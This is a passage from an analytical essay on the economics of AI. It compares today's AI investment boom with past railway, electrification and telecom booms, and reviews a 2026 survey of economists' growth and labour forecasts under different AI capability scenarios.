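The safest comparison uses money already spent or firmly planned. The five biggest spenders' capital expenditure is about 2.4% of US GDP in 2026. Even after a generous deduction for warehouses and foreign sites, this spending probably exceeds the telecom peak of 1.2–1.5%, but it is only a quarter to a third of the British railway peak.

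### What a boom says about growth

A bigger investment boom has not meant faster growth. The last column of the table gives Crafts's estimates of how much each technology added to labour productivity growth.

| Boom | Investment as a share of GDP | Added to productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| British railways | 7–10% at the peak in 1847 | 0.2 points a year, 1830–60 |
| US electrification | 1.1% on average, 1905–25 | 0.5 points a year, 1899–1929 |
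| US telecoms and internet | 1.2–1.5% at the peak, around 2000 | 1.45 points a year from all information technology, 1996–99 |

Of the three booms, the largest came with the smallest gain. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the gain in the last row includes the effects of computers as well as telecoms. Still, a forecaster couldn't use these figures to estimate growth from investment.

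The timing varies too. US productivity growth rose about five years before telecom investment peaked, but Britain took about 70 years after the railway peak to build the network that people had imagined in 1845. The economist Diane Coyle, quoted in The Indian Express' *AI's trillion-dollar bet*, says a revolutionary technology usually takes 10 to 50 years to affect productivity.

Booms are also common. By the dates in the different versions of Van Nieuwerburgh's paper, the US had a railway boom from 1870 to 1890, electrification from 1905 to 1925, interstate highways from 1956 to 1973 and telecoms from 1996 to 2003. They cover 68 of the 155 years from 1870 to 2024, or 44%, and none of them brought transformative growth. The earlier likelihood ratio of 2 for AI spending was based on a 45% chance of such spending when transformative AI is not near, which is consistent with this history.

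An AI boom on the scale that Van Nieuwerburgh forecasts would be larger than any of those four, and so rarer, which should raise the ratio. The increase should be modest, because Britain's railway boom was larger still and the country's growth rate hardly changed.

Booms have a much better record as evidence that a technology is important. People kept using railways, electricity, highways and the internet for decades afterwards. This record looks somewhat better than it should, because histories of technology seldom include booms like that of the 1820s.

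### Does revenue make AI different?

Defenders of the AI boom point out that fibre in 2000 had few users, while AI developers already have fast-growing revenue and their biggest backers are very profitable. In June 2026 *The Capex Cycle* described the build-out as paid for mostly from operating cash flow, but that has since become harder to defend. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) reports that the five biggest spenders' capital expenditure rose from 38% of their operating cash flow in 2020 to 69% in 2025, and that the companies' own forecasts imply 113% in 2026.

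Railway traffic receipts kept growing fast in the late 1840s, but each shareholder received less because the network, its running costs and the number of shares grew too. It is therefore useful to compare the growth of AI revenue with the growth of the equipment needed to produce it.

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the US AI industry would need about $3.55 trillion of revenue a year by 2032 to earn a 10% return on its investment. Anthropic and OpenAI now have combined revenue of about $118 billion a year. If they had to provide the whole amount, their revenue would have to grow by about 76% a year for six years. Other companies sell AI too, so the growth these two need is lower, but still high.

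If the industry reaches $3.55 trillion in revenue in 2032, that would be about 8% of US GDP, assuming GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. AI has the same share of output in the moderate scenario of Wachter and Wachter, where it adds 5% to GDP by 2030. The match is loose, because revenue isn't the same as output and some of it would come from abroad. Still, investors could earn everything they hope for while growth stayed far below any definition of transformative.

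If the revenue comes late, the equipment will have lost much of its value. Computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, and the rest goes on buildings and power supply. If the equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, the $67 spent on it out of every $100 in 2026 will be worth about $16 in 2031. Fibre laid in 2000 was still useful when internet traffic caught up. After an AI bust, companies could reuse the buildings and power lines but would have to buy most of the chips again, although the new chips would probably be much better for the price.

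## What economists and forecasters expect the indicators to do

There are too few historical cases to show how the indicators would differ between a world with extremely capable AI and one without it. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists and other groups to estimate the difference. Most respondents expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030 but the economic statistics to change only a little.

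### The survey and its scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. Respondents spent an average of about eight hours on the survey, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

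They first estimated how likely each of three levels of AI was by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all programming jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

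A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a human professional, whether or not companies were using it. A respondent could therefore expect both the rapid scenario and very little adoption without contradiction.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% probability, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The other groups gave the rapid scenario between 13% and 18%.

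### The median forecasts

The median economist expects US GDP to grow by 2.5% a year, both from 2025 to 2030 and from 2045 to 2050. That is close to the 2.4% average of the past five years, though higher than most official and private forecasts. If the rapid scenario happens, the median rises to 3.3% for the first period and 3.5% for the second. For 2045 to 2050, superforecasters expect 4.0% in that scenario, the public 4.5%, and AI experts (company staff and policy researchers together) 5.3%. All these forecasts are far below the 30% annual growth that Davidson calls explosive.

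Economists expect a larger change in the labour-force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The rate was 62.6% at the start of 2025. The median forecast for 2050 is 58.3%, or 55.0% in the rapid scenario, a level last seen before women entered the workforce in large numbers. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in the rapid scenario to AI, or about 10 million people.

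The table gives economists' median forecasts for 2030. Those for GDP and productivity are average yearly growth from 2025.

| Indicator | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | About 2.3% (year to third quarter of 2026) |
| Labour productivity growth | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.1% (year to third quarter of 2026) |
| Participation rate | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 62% (February 2026) |
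| Unemployment rate | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% (November 2026) |
| Labour share | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 53.0% (third quarter of 2026) |
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 3.4% (2024) |
| AI's share of US electricity use | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% | 1% (2024) |

The two measures of AI use differ about threefold between the slow and rapid scenarios, while GDP growth differs by 1.3 percentage points. AI use would therefore be a better early indicator than GDP of which scenario is happening. But heavy AI use does not imply explosive growth in these forecasts, because the same economists expect AI to be used in a quarter of all work hours and GDP to grow by 3.3%.

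The labour share is already below the median forecast for 2030 under the moderate scenario, but respondents started from a 2025 figure of 55.5%, so data revisions may explain part of the gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, lists the reasons economists gave for expecting modest growth. They noted that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, and they cited shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so.

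Estimates from economic models are mostly modest too. Karger and colleagues cite the Penn Wharton Budget Model, in which AI makes US GDP 1.5% larger by 2035 and 3.7% larger by 2075. The OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth over ten years in the countries most exposed to it. The upper end of that range would be about enough to raise productivity growth from the slow column to the rapid one.

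### How much the answers vary

The median forecasts come with wide uncertainty. For 2045 to 2050 in the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a 10% chance that growth would be below 1.0% and a 10% chance that it would be above 7.0%. The equivalent range for the participation rate in 2050 is 45.5% to 61%, and at the lower end tens of millions of people would have left the workforce.

About 23% of economists forecast growth of at least 5% a year by 2030 in the rapid scenario, compared with 36% of AI experts. Those economists' median forecast for the labor force participation rate in 2050 in the same scenario was 46.6%, compared with 58% for the other economists. Fast growth combined with a falling participation rate might be a better warning than either alone, because ordinary booms usually draw people into work and recessions lower growth.

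### What the experts disagree about

Karger and colleagues wanted to know whether experts disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve or about what capable AI would do to the economy. They split the variance of the growth forecasts into four parts, one for each source of variation. The variance is that of a growth rate drawn by picking a scenario at random according to the economists' probabilities, then an economist, and then a growth rate from the range that economist gave for the scenario.

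| Why the growth figure varies | Share of variance, 2025–30 |
|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists disagree about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Economists disagree about how likely the rapid scenario is | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for 16.1% of the variance in economists' forecasts, about 50 times the 0.3% that comes from disagreement about AI progress. The figures for 2045 to 2050 are similar. Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. A summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) attributes about 5% of the variance to disagreement about AI capabilities, but nearly all of that 5% comes from individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen.

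The values in the last two rows are small because these economists expect growth to be similar with or without the rapid scenario, so they don't show that the pace of AI progress is unimportant. If a scenario has probability *p* and changes growth by *d* points, it contributes *p*(1 − *p*)*d*² to the variance. With *p* at 14% and *d* at about one point, that is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12, compared with a total variance of about 2.2. If the economists expected the rapid scenario to add ten points to growth, its contribution would be 12, or about 85% of the new total.

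The split has two weaknesses. Karger and colleagues had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, so their split counts disagreement over which of those two is more likely as disagreement about economic effects. That disagreement is large, with the middle half of economists giving the slow scenario a probability between 17% and 60%. But median growth in the two scenarios differs by only 0.6 percentage points, so counting the disagreement correctly would reassign only about 1% of the variance. The more important weakness, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge, is that two people could imagine quite different AI under the label "rapid".

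News about AI capabilities should therefore change most economists' growth forecasts very little. A second survey supports this. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI specialists, asked a different sample about the same scenarios. The median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but the median growth forecast to 2030 was 2.5% a year in both.

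### What a growth alarm would do

If these economists are right, growth would usually stay below a 5% warning threshold even if AI outperformed people at most tasks. Their combined forecasts imply roughly a 22% chance that average growth from 2025 to 2030 would be above 5% in the rapid scenario, and roughly a 4% chance otherwise. Growth above 5% would raise the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to a little under half. Growth below 5% would lower it only to about 12%, which would be little reassurance to someone worried about very capable AI.

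A single quarter of growth is much weaker evidence. The first estimate for the third quarter of 2026 was 3.4%, close to the median for the rapid scenario. If the trend is 3.3% in the rapid scenario and 2.0% in the slow one, and quarterly growth typically differs from its trend by 2.5 percentage points, a reading of 3.4% is only about 1.2 times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. The revised figure of 4.3% is about 1.4 times as likely. Using the same test as for productivity, a forecaster would need about 15 quarters for an even chance of telling these two trends apart, and about 13 years to tell the rapid trend from the moderate one.

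The alarm would work much better if growth became explosive. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a response to the survey by one of its superforecasters, Bayesian Investor expects US growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, with a 10% chance that it will be below 11%. An alarm set at 5% would go off in almost all of that range. But this forecaster's median date for AI's effects on the whole economy to become obvious is early 2030. Both sides therefore expect roughly ordinary growth until then, so the absence of an alarm in 2027 or 2028 would not show which side was right.

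### Did respondents take the rapid scenario at face value?

Growth of 3.5% seems low for a world in which AI can run companies and robots can work in any factory. Bayesian Investor suspects that many respondents imagined rapid progress up to 2030 and then assumed it would stop, which let them avoid strange forecasts for later years. Bayesian Investor also argues that past delays in adopting technology are a poor guide, because very capable AI could start and run new companies without waiting for old ones to reorganise, and thinks many of the forecasts are too cautious by a factor of about ten.

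The argument about new companies is serious, but the claim that respondents ignored the scenario is harder to support. Many wrote about energy, chips and social unrest in a world of rapid progress. Growth forecasts for 2045 to 2050 in the rapid scenario were only slightly higher among economists who thought it more likely than most did (4.0% compared with 3.3%).

The timing of the questions is a bigger problem. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast ends at the start of that year, so the 3.3% figure mostly covers the years before the most capable AI has to exist. The next forecast starts in 2045, which leaves no figure for the 15 years in between, when companies would presumably be adopting the new AI. One economist quoted by Bayesian Investor expected much lower growth in 2045 to 2050 if the boom had ended by then. Someone with this view could expect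 years of growth above 5% around 2040 and still give an ordinary figure for both periods.

Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may also have stayed too close to past growth, which the survey displayed beside the question. Weighting the economists' answers to match the people invited lowered their median growth forecast for 2045 to 2050 in the rapid scenario from 4.0% to 3.5%. The low response rate is harder to correct for. Bayesian Investor notes that only 30 of about 2,200 AI company employees on the original list took part, and suggests that those who expected the most from AI may have been too busy. The 14% probability that economists gave the rapid scenario may be out of date too, because they answered before AI systems proved famous open conjectures later in 2026, although that scenario also requires very capable robots.

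Finally, the questions could not capture small chances of extreme growth. Respondents gave their median, 10th percentile and 90th percentile forecasts of growth. An economist who thought there was a 5% chance of 30% growth could correctly give 5% growth as the 90th percentile, and the answers would not show the chance of 30% growth.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in an earlier tournament gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. They gave a 13% chance that by then AI would be a cheap and full substitute for human labour, or would have transformed the economy to the same degree. Together, these forecasts imply that such AI would lead to such a jump in growth less than a third of the time, even if it were the only possible cause.
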